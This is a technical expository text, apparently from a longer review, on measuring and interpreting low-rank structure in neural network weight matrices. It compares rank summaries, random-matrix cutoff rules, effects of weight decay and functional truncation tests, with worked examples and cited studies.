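A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1 has energy 100 + 100 = 200, so its stable rank is 200/100 = 2. The fourth powers add up to 10,100, which gives a participation ratio of 40,000/10,100, or about 4. For the effective rank, the singular values sum to 110, so the first has a share of 1/11 and each of the others 1/110. The entropy is (1/11) log 11 + (10/11) log 110 ≈ 4.49, and its exponential is about 89. Keeping 90% of the energy, or 180, requires the first direction and 80 others. Keeping 99% requires the first and 98 others.

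The table compares this matrix with two others. The second matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 0.01. The third has a hundred singular values, each half the one before. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) uses this pattern to show how far stable rank and exact rank can differ.

| Summary | 10, then a hundred 1s | 10, then 999 of 0.01 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … |
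|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Participation ratio | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Effective rank | 89 | 63 | 4 |
| k for 90% of the energy | 81 | 1 | 2 |
| k for 99% of the energy | 99 | 1 | 4 |
| Exact rank | 101 | 1,000 | 100 |

The first matrix looks low-rank only by stable rank and participation ratio, but truncating it to rank 4 would leave a relative error of 70%. The second has an effective rank of 63, but truncating it to rank 1 leaves an error of only 3%. The third is close to low-rank by every measure except the exact rank.

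The stable rank depends only on the largest singular value and the total energy, and small perturbations barely change it. No direction holds more energy than the first, so k directions hold at most a fraction k/(stable rank) of the total. Truncating a matrix with a stable rank of 300 to k = 50 therefore keeps at most a sixth of its energy. A high stable rank is good evidence against a low-rank description, but a low stable rank is poor evidence for one. If the stable rank is 2, the first direction holds half of the energy, and the other half could lie in one direction or in thousands.

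One dominant direction can also keep the stable rank low when the matrix has many other substantial directions. Ipsen and Saibaba show that deleting a column can raise the stable rank, although it can never raise the exact rank. Their example is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are all 1 except for one larger entry. With a hundred ones and a 10, it has the first spectrum in the table. Deleting the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank from 2 to 100, while the exact rank falls from 101 to 100. In a transformer, the shared offset that centring removes can have the same effect as the 10.

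The participation ratio takes every direction into account but weights strong ones heavily. If we make two independent random picks, choosing each direction with probability equal to its share of the energy, the participation ratio is 1 divided by the chance that the picks agree. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls that chance the collision probability. In the first matrix, both picks land on the dominant direction a quarter of the time and almost never agree otherwise, so the ratio is about 4. The participation ratio is a reasonable measure of how evenly the main directions share the energy.

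Because the effective rank uses unsquared singular values, weak directions contribute more to it than to the energy. The 999 weak directions of the second matrix hold 0.1% of the energy but make up half of the sum of the singular values. The effective rank is therefore useful for detecting whether training is shrinking the tail, but it is a misleading count of the directions needed for an accurate approximation.

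Roy and Vetterli interpret the effective rank as a count. They consider products of many independent random vectors whose variances along perpendicular directions are the singular values. The number of coefficients needed to describe such a product grows like the effective rank raised to the number of vectors, so the effective rank is the average number of significant coefficients per vector. But when a weight matrix receives inputs with no preferred direction, the variances of its output are the squared singular values. The corresponding count for the outputs would use the entropy of the energy shares, σ²/Σσ², and is 20 instead of 89 for the first matrix.

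Only the energy cutoff gives the error for a particular truncated matrix, so it is the number to report when someone proposes replacing W with W_k. However, it does not show the shape of the spectrum. A matrix with a hundred equal singular values needs k = 90 to keep 90% of the energy, close to the k = 81 needed for the first matrix, even though only the first matrix has a dominant direction.

### Different formulas under the same name

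A researcher could report an "effective rank" of 2, 4, 20 or 89 for the first matrix in the table, depending on the definition. Ipsen and Saibaba note that the stable rank is also called the effective rank. *Differential Functionalism* uses the term for the participation ratio. An online guide to interpretability methods, Mechanistic Validity's *B02 — Effective Rank*, defines it with squared singular values, which gives 20. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) mentions the squared version as a variant of Roy and Vetterli's formula. An effective rank reported without its formula is therefore hard to compare with one from another paper.

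Li shows that the formulas based on squares all come from Rényi entropies, a family of entropies with an adjustable order. The order is infinity for the stable rank, 2 for the participation ratio and 1 for the ordinary entropy of the energy shares. Lower orders give small singular values more weight, so the result stays the same or rises as the order falls. Here the result rises from 2 to 4 to 20. Roy and Vetterli's version is higher still because it does not square the singular values.

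Which measure is more cautious depends on the claim. *BenchScope* (2026) counts how many independent things a set of AI benchmarks measures, and uses the participation ratio because an inflated count would make the benchmarks look broader than they are. For a claim that a matrix is effectively low-rank, the risk is a count that is too low, so the effective rank is safer. Reporting several summaries is better still. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of low-rank training, reports effective rank, stable rank, and the number of singular values above a fixed threshold. Rescaling the whole matrix can change the threshold count but not the other two.

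### Effective rank as a guide to truncation

Andriianov and colleagues chose effective rank over stable rank because it gave them a usable threshold for truncation. They proposed spectral weight decay, which subtracts roughly the same amount from every singular value at each training step instead of scaling them all equally. Subtracting 0.1 from singular values of 10 and 1 removes 1% of the first and 10% of the second, so smaller singular values shrink proportionally faster. In a language model trained this way, they found that cutting each matrix to its effective rank preserved the model's quality, while cutting further damaged it sharply. The stable rank gave no such threshold, because it can stay near 1 when one singular value is much larger than the rest, even if the model uses many of the other directions.

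Their main training example is a model with 257 million parameters. Training it with a decay coefficient of 0.7 instead of zero made its final mean effective rank 2.17 times lower and its validation loss (the prediction error on text held out from training) 1.10% higher. The mean excludes the token embeddings and the output head. In a separate test on a 124-million-parameter model, plain truncation made the model 1.43 times smaller and raised the validation loss from 3.113 to 3.149. Spectral weight decay also made a 500-million-parameter model more compressible. With a method that uses sample inputs to improve the truncation, and an allowed loss increase of 4%, the model could be made 1.89 times smaller, compared with 1.14 times after ordinary weight decay.

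These results show that training can make language models much closer to low-rank with little loss of quality. They are weaker evidence that the effective rank is a safe cutoff in general. Spectral weight decay had already shrunk the weak directions in these models. It had little effect on the token embeddings and output head, and truncating those matrices to their effective ranks sharply reduced quality. The effective rank formula also doesn't create a threshold. In the matrix with a hundred singular values of 1, truncating to the effective rank of 89 would keep 88 of those directions and delete 12 that are equally strong.

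A larger comparison found no single best summary. In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Mingxue Xu (2026) compressed Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters by four SVD-based methods, then looked for formulas that predicted the loss of accuracy from the weights and the degree of compression. One of the methods, ASVD, rescales the weights by the typical size of their inputs before truncating. For ASVD, the share of parameters kept multiplied by the mean stable rank predicted the loss well, with a correlation of 0.890 for attention layers and 0.839 for MLPs. When Xu combined all the ASVD results, effective rank did better than stable rank, with a correlation of 0.773.

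For plain truncation, the best overall formula used neither summary and reached a correlation of only 0.280. Xu tried 42 formula templates and an automated search, and reported the best result for each case, so even the high correlations are probably somewhat optimistic. A researcher who plans to truncate W without considering its inputs cannot rely on either index to predict the damage.

### Effective rank and model performance

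Researchers also use the effective rank as a sign of how well a model has trained. Studies of Pythia, a family of openly released language models, had linked a low effective rank in the unembedding matrix to small models that get worse near the end of training. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this link on 108 models that follow the design of OLMo, another open family. They trained 18 models at each of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings, and varied the batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of data (8 to 128 billion tokens).

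Across all the models, the Spearman correlation (which compares orderings) between effective rank and loss was −0.699, so models with a higher effective rank tended to predict text better. Controlling for the training settings weakened the correlation to −0.130, which was not statistically significant. Adding effective rank to model size, computation and amount of data did not improve predictions of loss. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks anywhere from about 40% to 80% of the maximum.

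The training settings affected both quantities. As the batch size grew, the effective rank rose throughout, while the loss first fell and then rose. Stronger weight decay also raised the effective rank. This does not contradict the theorem that weight decay limits the rank of a trained matrix, because the theorem concerns how many directions recent updates can fill, while the effective rank also falls when a few directions outgrow the others. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that strong decay keeps any one direction from dominating. Andriianov and colleagues compared several optimisers at the same ordinary weight decay and found that Muon and SOAP produced higher effective ranks than the rest.

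To test whether a low effective rank causes the late decline in Pythia, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model configured like the Pythia model of that size, except that attention and the MLP ran one after the other instead of side by side. The Pythia model's effective rank dropped abruptly as its loss rose, but the new model showed neither change. When the researchers trained it on less data with small batches, its effective rank became much lower and its loss still did not rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause the decline, although it may have other drawbacks. The smallest models with weak weight decay performed well at very low effective ranks but lost much of that performance when the researchers stored their weights in fewer bits.

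The relationship may be stronger in larger models. After controlling for training settings, the correlation was −0.483 and statistically significant for the 75-million-parameter models, but close to zero for the 4- and 8-million-parameter models. This result is tentative because there were only 18 models of each size, and all of these models are tiny by current standards.

Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing effective ranks only between models with matched training settings. Comparing heads within one model meets that condition, and Mechanistic Validity recommends doing so. The procedure in its guide is to compute the effective rank of every head's QK and OV matrices, then compare the heads in a proposed circuit (a group of components thought to perform a task) with the rest. A lower value suggests that the circuit's heads apply simpler linear maps, but according to the guide, a low-rank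 head may be irrelevant to the task and a high-rank head critical.

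## Choosing a cutoff and comparing with random matrices

Researchers choose k by looking for a gap in the singular values, by keeping a fixed share of the energy, or by estimating which singular values noise alone could have produced. These rules agree when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, but they can differ widely when the singular values decrease smoothly. The table shows the results of applying five such rules to a 64-by-64 matrix whose singular values fall exponentially from 10 to 0.6, roughly like those of the GPT-2 medium attention head described earlier.

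| Rule | k | Energy kept | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between neighbours | 1 | 9% | 96% |
| Gavish-Donoho threshold | 8 | 51% | 70% |
| Upper Marchenko-Pastur edge | 12 | 66% | 58% |
| 90% of the energy | 26 | 90% | 31% |
| 99% of the energy | 49 | 99% | 10% |

### Gaps and energy shares

The most common informal rule is to plot the singular values in order and cut at the "elbow", where the curve bends. There is no agreed formula for the elbow. One version picks the k with the largest difference σ_k − σ_(k+1), and another picks the k with the largest ratio σ_k/σ_(k+1). Both assume that W consists of a few strong terms plus a much weaker remainder. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) gives an example that fits this assumption, a 100-by-100 noise matrix with two added terms of strengths 2.5 and 1.7. The singular values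 of the noise end near 2, while the two added terms appear at about 2.9 and 2.3, so the elbow comes after the second value.

An exponential spectrum has no elbow. The ratios between consecutive singular values are all equal, and the largest difference is always the first. The apparent bend on a linear plot moves when the plotted range changes, because any stretch of an exponential curve looks like any other once rescaled. If the singular values follow a power law, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., both formulas return k = 1 regardless of how much energy lies in the tail.

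The energy cutoff, the smallest k that keeps a share p of the energy, requires no assumptions about noise. But the matrix doesn't determine p, and on a smooth spectrum k depends largely on the p chosen. For the matrix in the table, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 raises k from 26 to 33. With a heavy tail, one very large singular value can hold enough energy to meet the cutoff by itself. If a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of noise has entries with variance 1/1,000, adding a single term of strength 100 puts 91% of the energy in one direction. With p = 0.9, the rule then returns k = 1 regardless of what the other 999 directions contain.

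Even a well-defined k is hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, half of the directions hold 90% of the energy in a matrix of pure noise, so finding the same in a trained matrix is not by itself evidence of structure.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

Suppose W has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance s². Let β = m/n. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives the distribution that the singular values approach as the matrix grows with β fixed. After division by s√n, their density is

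f(x) = √(4β − (x² − 1 − β)²) / (πβx)

for x between 1 − √β and 1 + √β, and zero elsewhere. In the original units, the singular values lie between a lower edge of s(√n − √m) and an upper edge of s(√n + √m). This range is the bulk. The entries do not have to be Gaussian.

For a square matrix, β = 1 and the density simplifies to √(4 − x²)/π between 0 and 2. This special case is the quarter-circle law. To find how much energy the strongest directions hold, write the cutoff as x = 2 cos(θ/2), where θ = 0 keeps nothing and θ = π keeps everything. Integrating f from the cutoff to 2 gives the share of directions kept. Integrating x²f gives the share of energy, because the mean of x² is 1. The results are

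share of directions = (θ − sin θ)/π

share of energy = (θ − ½ sin 2θ)/π

The energy share reaches 90% at θ ≈ 2.328, where the share of directions is 51%, and 99% at θ ≈ 2.777, where the share of directions is 77%.

The energy formula also holds for rectangular matrices if the cutoff is x² = 1 + β + 2√β cos θ. The share of directions becomes

(2/π) ∫₀^θ sin²t / (1 + β + 2√β cos t) dt

which is larger, because the singular values of a long, thin random matrix are more nearly equal:

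| Shape | Directions for 90% of the energy | Directions for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 51% | 77% |
| 2 to 1 | 66% | 93% |
| 4 to 1 | 76% | 97% |
| 16 to 1 | 85% | 98% |

An MLP matrix is often about four times as long as it is wide. If the top half of its singular directions hold 90% of the energy, it is more concentrated than a random matrix of the same shape, but a square attention matrix with 90% of its energy in the top half is not. In Yongzhong Xu's two smaller models, the weight changes come close to the baseline for a square random matrix at both 90% and 99% of the energy.

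Single-number summaries need baselines too. In a large square random matrix, the stable rank is a quarter of the width, the participation ratio is half, and the effective rank is about 80%. A 512-by-512 matrix with a stable rank of 128 may therefore contain no structure.

Products of random matrices do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. A single square random matrix has a participation ratio of about half its width, while the product of two has a ratio of about a third. The effect is smaller in an attention head, because its factors are long and thin. With a 64-dimensional head and a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, the OV matrix has a participation ratio of about 57 at initialization. The simplest way to get a baseline for a product is to multiply random factors of the same shapes and compute the SVD.

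A weight matrix can match the random baseline even if it has learned something. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, describe a network trained to imitate another network with random weights. Even if the trained network copied those weights perfectly, its spectrum would look like noise.

### Cutting at the edge of the bulk

The next rule keeps only the singular values that noise would be unlikely to produce:

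σ > s(√m + √n)

It assumes that W is the sum of a low-rank signal and noise with independent entries of equal variance. When this is true, the edge is a precise boundary, and *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes it as very sharp even for a single finite matrix. The largest singular value of the noise fluctuates slightly around the edge, following the Tracy-Widom distribution, and some methods raise the cutoff to allow for this. For a 512-by-512 matrix, a cutoff that pure noise exceeds 10% of the time is only 0.2% above the edge.

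Estimating s is harder. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, applied the rule to 11 pretrained transformers. They estimated the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter one. For a square matrix, the standard formula then puts the edge at 1.41 times the median singular value, compared with 2.48 times under the quarter-circle law.

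With the lower edge, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of pure noise would have about 1,290 singular values above the cutoff, holding 72% of its energy. The query matrices of Llama 2 7B averaged 1,519 such values, with 88% of the energy, and its value matrices averaged 1,392, with 79%. Noise could therefore account for most of each count, so the counts are poor estimates of how many directions the model learned.

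The same study also shows that deleting everything below the cutoff is unsafe. Dewage and colleagues counted the singular values above the cutoff in the attention matrices of Llama 2 7B, then removed the same number at random from those below it. Accuracy on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%. When they removed about a fifth of the singular values of Llama 3 8B's value matrices, all from below the cutoff, MMLU accuracy fell from 66.0% to 25.4%.

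The edge rule still returns a number on a smooth spectrum, but it has little meaning. In the 64-by-64 example, the median singular value is 2.45, so the estimated edge is 6.06 and k is 12. The spectrum has no break at that point. Because the matrix contains no noise, the median measures only the middle of the exponential decline.

Heavy-tailed entries cause the opposite error, because noise alone can produce singular values above the edge. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) explains that a finite random matrix with moderately heavy-tailed entries has a Marchenko-Pastur bulk followed by a tail of larger singular values. Those values come from a few unusually large entries, not a pattern across the matrix. Researchers disagree about how often trained networks have heavy-tailed spectra. Thamm and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that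 a power law did not describe the largest singular values in most cases.

The comparison with a random matrix also depends on the source of the noise. Thamm and colleagues attribute the random bulk of their classifiers to the initial weights, which training left partly in place. If weight decay has erased the initial weights, any remaining noise comes from the training updates, whose entries may not be independent or have equal variance.

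### The Gavish-Donoho threshold

A singular value just above the edge is probably not pure noise, but its singular vectors may be so inaccurate that keeping the term makes the estimate of the underlying matrix worse. Gavish and Donoho calculated how large the singular value must be for keeping the term to improve the estimate.

Suppose we add one term of strength x to a square matrix of noise with s = 1/√n, so that the bulk ends at 2. The term produces a singular value outside the bulk only if x is greater than 1. That singular value is x + 1/x, and the squared cosine between each observed singular vector and the true one is 1 − 1/x². Keeping the observed term gives a squared error of 2 + 3/x² relative to the true signal, while deleting it gives x². The two errors are equal when x² = 3, which corresponds to an observed singular value of √3 + 1/√3 = 4/√3.

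The rule for a square matrix with known noise is therefore to keep

σ > (4/√3) s√n ≈ 2.309 s√n

If the noise level is unknown, the cutoff is 2.858 times the median singular value. For other shapes, with n the longer side, the factor 4/√3 becomes

√(2(β + 1) + 8β / (β + 1 + √(β² + 14β + 1)))

For a 4-to-1 matrix this is 1.758, and the factor for the median is 1.837. The threshold outperforms truncation at the true rank, even though choosing it doesn't require knowing that rank. In the worst case for a square matrix, its squared error is 3 units per signal direction, compared with 5 for truncation at the true rank.

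The calculation also limits how far one can interpret the remaining directions. At the threshold, the squared cosine between the observed and true vectors is 2/3, which is an angle of about 35 degrees. Just above the edge of the bulk, the two vectors are almost perpendicular, so a researcher who cuts there and tries to explain every remaining direction may be explaining noise.

Gavish and Donoho assume white noise and a signal whose rank is small and stays fixed as the matrix grows. In their simulations with 50-by-50 matrices, the predicted errors were already inaccurate when the signal had rank 4. On a smooth spectrum, the median singular value again reflects signal as well as noise, so the threshold is too high. In the 64-by-64 example, it keeps 8 directions, leaving a relative error of 70%. With a heavy tail, it may keep large singular values that come from a few extreme entries.

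Even when its assumptions are true, the rule minimises the distance to the signal hidden in W, not to W. It is a way to look for learned directions, so a small k from this rule is not evidence that W_k is close to W.

### A test of random-matrix thresholds on trained networks

*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, December 2025) compared two ways of finding the edge of the bulk. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) scales the Marchenko-Pastur distribution to match the middle 60% of the singular values. Gaussian broadening smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the Marchenko-Pastur density to the result. Nishikawa and colleagues added a Tracy-Widom correction to the edge and counted the singular values above the corrected edge as signal.

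To judge a threshold, they estimated the squared cosine between each retained singular vector and the corresponding vector of the hidden signal. Their metric is a weighted average of these estimates, with more weight on singular values further above the threshold. The estimates were accurate on artificial matrices with two known signal terms. For a 100-by-200 matrix, they were 0.939 and 0.860, and the true values were 0.940 and 0.859.

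They then trained a multilayer perceptron and two convolutional networks, an enlarged LeNet and AlexNet, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They chose these architectures partly because Thamm and colleagues had rejected heavy tails in them. The two methods usually gave similar counts:

| Matrix | Maximum rank | Data | BEMA | Gaussian broadening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
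| Perceptron, second layer | 512 | MNIST | 20 | 17 |
| Perceptron, second layer | 512 | CIFAR-10 | 95 | 112 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 500 | MNIST | 53 | 53 |
| LeNet, first fully connected layer | 500 | CIFAR-10 | 138 | 117 |
| AlexNet, third convolutional layer | 576 | CIFAR-10 | 85 | 89 |

The metric differed little between the methods. For the perceptron's second layer on CIFAR-10, it was 0.920 for BEMA and 0.929 for Gaussian broadening. The counts were generally higher on CIFAR-10, but the Marchenko-Pastur law also fit less well there, so it is unclear how much of the increase reflects additional learned directions.

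Nishikawa and colleagues increased the number of directions kept from one to 20% of the total and found that the metric correlated with test accuracy at 0.85 to 0.93. This is weaker support than it seems, because accuracy tends to rise as directions are added, so any metric that also rises will correlate with it. The metric also relies on the same model of signal plus noise as the threshold it is used to evaluate, because the true signal in a trained network is unknown.

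Truncating every layer of LeNet on CIFAR-10 gave an accuracy of 76.3% with either method. Choosing the method with the higher metric for each layer gave 76.4%, with a reported compression of 69.2%. An earlier algorithm that learns the rank of each layer reached 72.6%, with a compression of 32.0%. The paper does not give the accuracy of the untruncated LeNet, so the effect of truncation on accuracy is unknown.

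For the perceptron on MNIST, removing the singular values inside the bulk lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, which more than tripled the error rate. Some of the supposed noise was therefore useful, even in a small network that suits the theory fairly well.

### Low rank caused by weight decay

A trained matrix's singular values can be much more concentrated than a random matrix's for reasons that have little to do with the task. In attention layers, the most likely cause is weight decay, because decay on two factors A and B favours a low-rank product ABᵀ.

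Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, start from an inequality:

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

The left side contains the squared Frobenius norms of the factors, and the right side is the nuclear norm of ABᵀ, the sum of its singular values. The two sides are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, meaning that the factors share each singular value evenly. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this condition holds at every stationary point of training with such a penalty, and that the gap between the two sides shrinks exponentially in an idealised version of gradient descent. Penalising the size of the factors therefore soon amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of the product.

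In a single matrix, weight decay of strength λ pulls a singular value σ down with force λσ, so a weak push from the loss can sustain a small singular value. In a product of two matrices, each factor holds √σ. Decay pulls each factor down with force λ√σ, and the push from the loss on each factor is multiplied by the √σ in the other. The √σ cancels, so the push must equal λ to balance the decay, however small σ is. Any direction that the loss pushes less strongly than this shrinks to zero, which lowers the rank.

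In a simple linear network with suitably scaled inputs, a penalty of strength λ lowers each target singular value by λ and sets those at or below λ to zero. With targets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 and λ = 0.4, the largest three shrink to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in the product of the weight matrices, and the other two become zero. With a single matrix, the same penalty would divide all five targets by 1.4, and the matrix would keep its full rank.

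Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters, varying the weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. Stronger decay lowered the rank of both the QK and OV matrices, and even the usual setting of 0.1 gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. A vision transformer behaved similarly. With MLP decay fixed at 0.1, the language models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 11.72 without attention decay, 11.67 at 0.1 and 11.70 at 0.25. The rank in these models therefore depended heavily on a training setting that had little effect on how well they predicted text.

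The evidence from Llama 2 7B is less direct. Kobayashi and colleagues found that matching rows of its query and key matrices had nearly equal norms, as did matching parts of its value and output matrices. In every head, the two sides of the inequality were almost equal. This suggests that weight decay acted as a nuclear-norm penalty, but does not establish that the matrices were low-rank, because the two sides can be equal at any rank. Because Llama 2 uses rotary position embeddings, the theorem strictly applies only to its value and output matrices.

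A later, larger-scale study by Han and colleagues found a weaker effect. In their billion-parameter OLMo-2 models, the default weight decay of 0.1 left both the QK and OV matrices close to full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK matrix but hardly changed that of the OV matrix. In their models based on Llama 2, the rank of the OV matrix stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0, but above that both the rank and the model's performance collapsed. Weight decay is therefore a plausible explanation for a low-rank QK matrix after unusually strong decay, but a poor one for a low-rank OV matrix in a model trained with default settings.

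Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, followed spectra throughout training in an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model. In all four, the largest singular values grew faster than the rest, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell. Stronger decay increased the fall. (Their "effective rank" is the entropy of the scaled singular values, without the exponential, divided by the maximum rank. This makes changes look small: halving Roy and Vetterli's index for a 512-dimensional random matrix lowers the entropy by only about 11%.)

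Effective rank can fall without weight decay. Yunis and colleagues also trained a small transformer on modular addition. With 30% of the possible examples and strong decay, the network grokked as its matrices became low-rank, but without decay neither happened. With 90% of the examples and no decay, the network generalised and its effective rank still fell. Kulkarni and colleagues later found that stronger decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix in small language models, so decay does not always lower effective rank.

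Other training settings can also change the number of large singular values. Nishikawa and colleagues trained the same perceptron on MNIST with batches of 64 and 256 images. The smaller batches left more singular values above the bulk, although the two networks were almost equally accurate, at 98.43% and 98.24%. With the learning rate and the number of passes through the data fixed, the smaller batches also meant four times as many updates, which may explain the difference.

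### Controls

Three comparisons help to separate these causes. Each should use the same SVD, cutoff rule and preprocessing as the trained matrix.

The initial matrix shows what the architecture and initialisation produce before any training. Thamm and colleagues compared the singular values of a 512 × 512 layer in an image classifier before and after training. Before training, the Marchenko-Pastur law described the whole spectrum. Afterwards, a slightly modified version still described most of it, but some singular values lay beyond the initial range. If the initial weights are not available, a new random draw from the same distribution can replace them, provided any products and folded gains are computed the same way.

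Shuffling a trained matrix's entries keeps their distribution, including any heavy tail, but destroys their arrangement. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) shuffle each matrix, fit the Marchenko-Pastur law and count the singular values that remain above its edge. In one layer of a digit classifier trained without weight decay, they found none before the network generalised or at its best test accuracy, but nine after very long training, when test accuracy had collapsed.

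Prakash and Martin use these survivors as a warning of possible overfitting. In a test of low rank, they are a reason to compare W with its own shuffled version as well as with the theoretical edge. An outlier can come from a single entry larger than about √n standard deviations, wherever the shuffle puts it, or from a nonzero average. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an average of just over 3% of the standard deviation is enough. Subtracting the average first removes the second cause.

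When the matrix is a product, such as a head's OV matrix, the control should shuffle the value and output matrices separately and then multiply them. Shuffling the entries of a 1,024-by-1,024 OV matrix directly would remove its rank limit of 64 and give a full-rank matrix, and any head would look low-rank by comparison.

Neither control can separate the effect of the task from that of weight decay. That requires another network with the same architecture, optimiser, decay and number of steps that did not learn the task. A checkpoint from before a network grokked is convenient, but decay has had less time to act on it. A network can be trained for the full number of steps on too few examples to generalise, or on random labels. However, a network trained on random labels still memorises its examples, and Yunis and colleagues found that such networks had a higher rank than those trained on true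 labels. A stricter control would redraw the labels at every step, leaving almost nothing to memorise. If its matrices became as low-rank as those of the network that learned the task, the training procedure alone would be enough to explain the low rank.

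## Testing the truncated matrix inside the network

The functional test shows directly whether the network still works at rank k, which the earlier cutoffs can't do because they don't require running it. The researcher runs the original network on a set of test inputs and saves its outputs, then replaces one weight matrix W with W_k, keeps all other weights fixed, and runs the same inputs again. Repeating this for every k gives a curve of performance against rank. With a language model, both versions should be given the same text, because if each continued its own text, later differences would reflect the different words as well as the truncation.

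Running the network at full rank checks the code, since the outputs should match the originals up to rounding. Setting k = 0 shows how well the network does without the matrix, when the residual stream still carries information past it. Suppose a network scores 95% normally, 90% without the matrix and 91% at rank 10. The truncated network keeps 96% of its original accuracy, but the ten directions restore only a fifth of the accuracy lost by removing the matrix.

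### Measuring what changes

The common yardsticks are:

- Accuracy, the share of inputs for which the right answer has the largest output.
- Loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss.
- KL divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the original and truncated networks give each answer.
- Total variation, ½ Σ |p − q|, which compares the same probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1.
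- Relative output change, the length of the difference between the two output vectors divided by the length of the original one. If a softmax follows, the mean of each vector should come off first, since it does not affect the probabilities.

Accuracy and loss measure how well the truncated network performs its task, while the other three metrics measure how closely it reproduces the original network and can be computed without labels.

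Accuracy is insensitive to changes in the network's outputs when the margin is large. The margin is the gap between the output for the correct answer and the largest output for a wrong one. In the example below, a network chooses among four answers, the first of which is correct, and truncation changes its outputs by (−4, 2, 1, 1) on each of two inputs.

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
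| Outputs before | 9, 1, −4, −6 | 7, 6, −5, −8 |
| Outputs after | 5, 3, −3, −5 | 3, 8, −4, −7 |
| Margin before | 8 | 1 |
| Margin after | 2 | −5 |
| Relative output change | 41% | 36% |
| Total variation | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 3.1 |
| Loss | 0.0003 to 0.13 | 0.31 to 5.0 |
| Answer | still correct | now wrong |

The outputs for the first input change more in relative terms, but the answer stays the same. A change of length d can move the gap between two outputs by at most √2 d, which is 6.6 here, so no change of this length can reverse a margin of 8. If every input were like the first, accuracy would stay at 100% while the outputs moved by 41%. Margins often grow during training, so the rank needed to preserve accuracy can fall even if the outputs depend on as many directions as before.

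Accuracy can also stay level because gains and losses cancel. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared language models with compressed copies, most of which stored the weights in fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but in many cases 5% or more of the answers switched between right and wrong. Wrong answers had smaller margins and therefore changed more often. In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct answers on MMLU changed, as did 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Perplexity has a similar weakness, since a lower probability for one word can offset a higher one for another.

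Felicio (2026) later compared these measures on a much larger scale in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions at which the model's top choice changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. For small perturbations, this share grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only halved the number of changed choices. The constant in that relationship varied fourfold between models and datasets. When two copies came from different models and datasets, the one with the lower KL divergence had more changed choices in 11% of pairs, compared with 0.2% when both came from the same model and dataset.

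KL divergence is therefore suitable for a sweep over k in one network, while total variation is easier to compare between networks. None of Felicio's copies was an SVD truncation, and total variation nearly matches the changed choices only if the compression disturbs the outputs much as random noise would. Anyone who can run both versions can count the changed choices directly.

Closeness to the original does not determine accuracy either. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B at the same KL divergence on school mathematics problems. The two methods changed the model's top choice about equally often, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8. A functional test therefore needs at least one measure of closeness to the original and at least one of accuracy.

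### Two counts of directions

Mehendale and Chopra applied both kinds of measure to two small networks trained to add numbers modulo 97. The first is an MLP with 128 hidden units, each of which squares its input. They trained it with squared-error loss to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other 96, and repeated the training from 15 random starting points. The second is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and a 128-dimensional residual stream, trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. They trained 30 of these transformers, and 29 grokked.

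For each matrix they found the smallest k that keeps 99% of the test accuracy, here called the accuracy count. They also found the smallest k that keeps the outputs within 10% of their original values, the output count. The 10% refers to the relative output change over all test inputs together. For the first layer of the MLP, the two counts behave very differently:

| Training step | Test accuracy | Accuracy count | Output count | Median margin |
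|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 119 | 122 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 65 | 122 | 0.47 |
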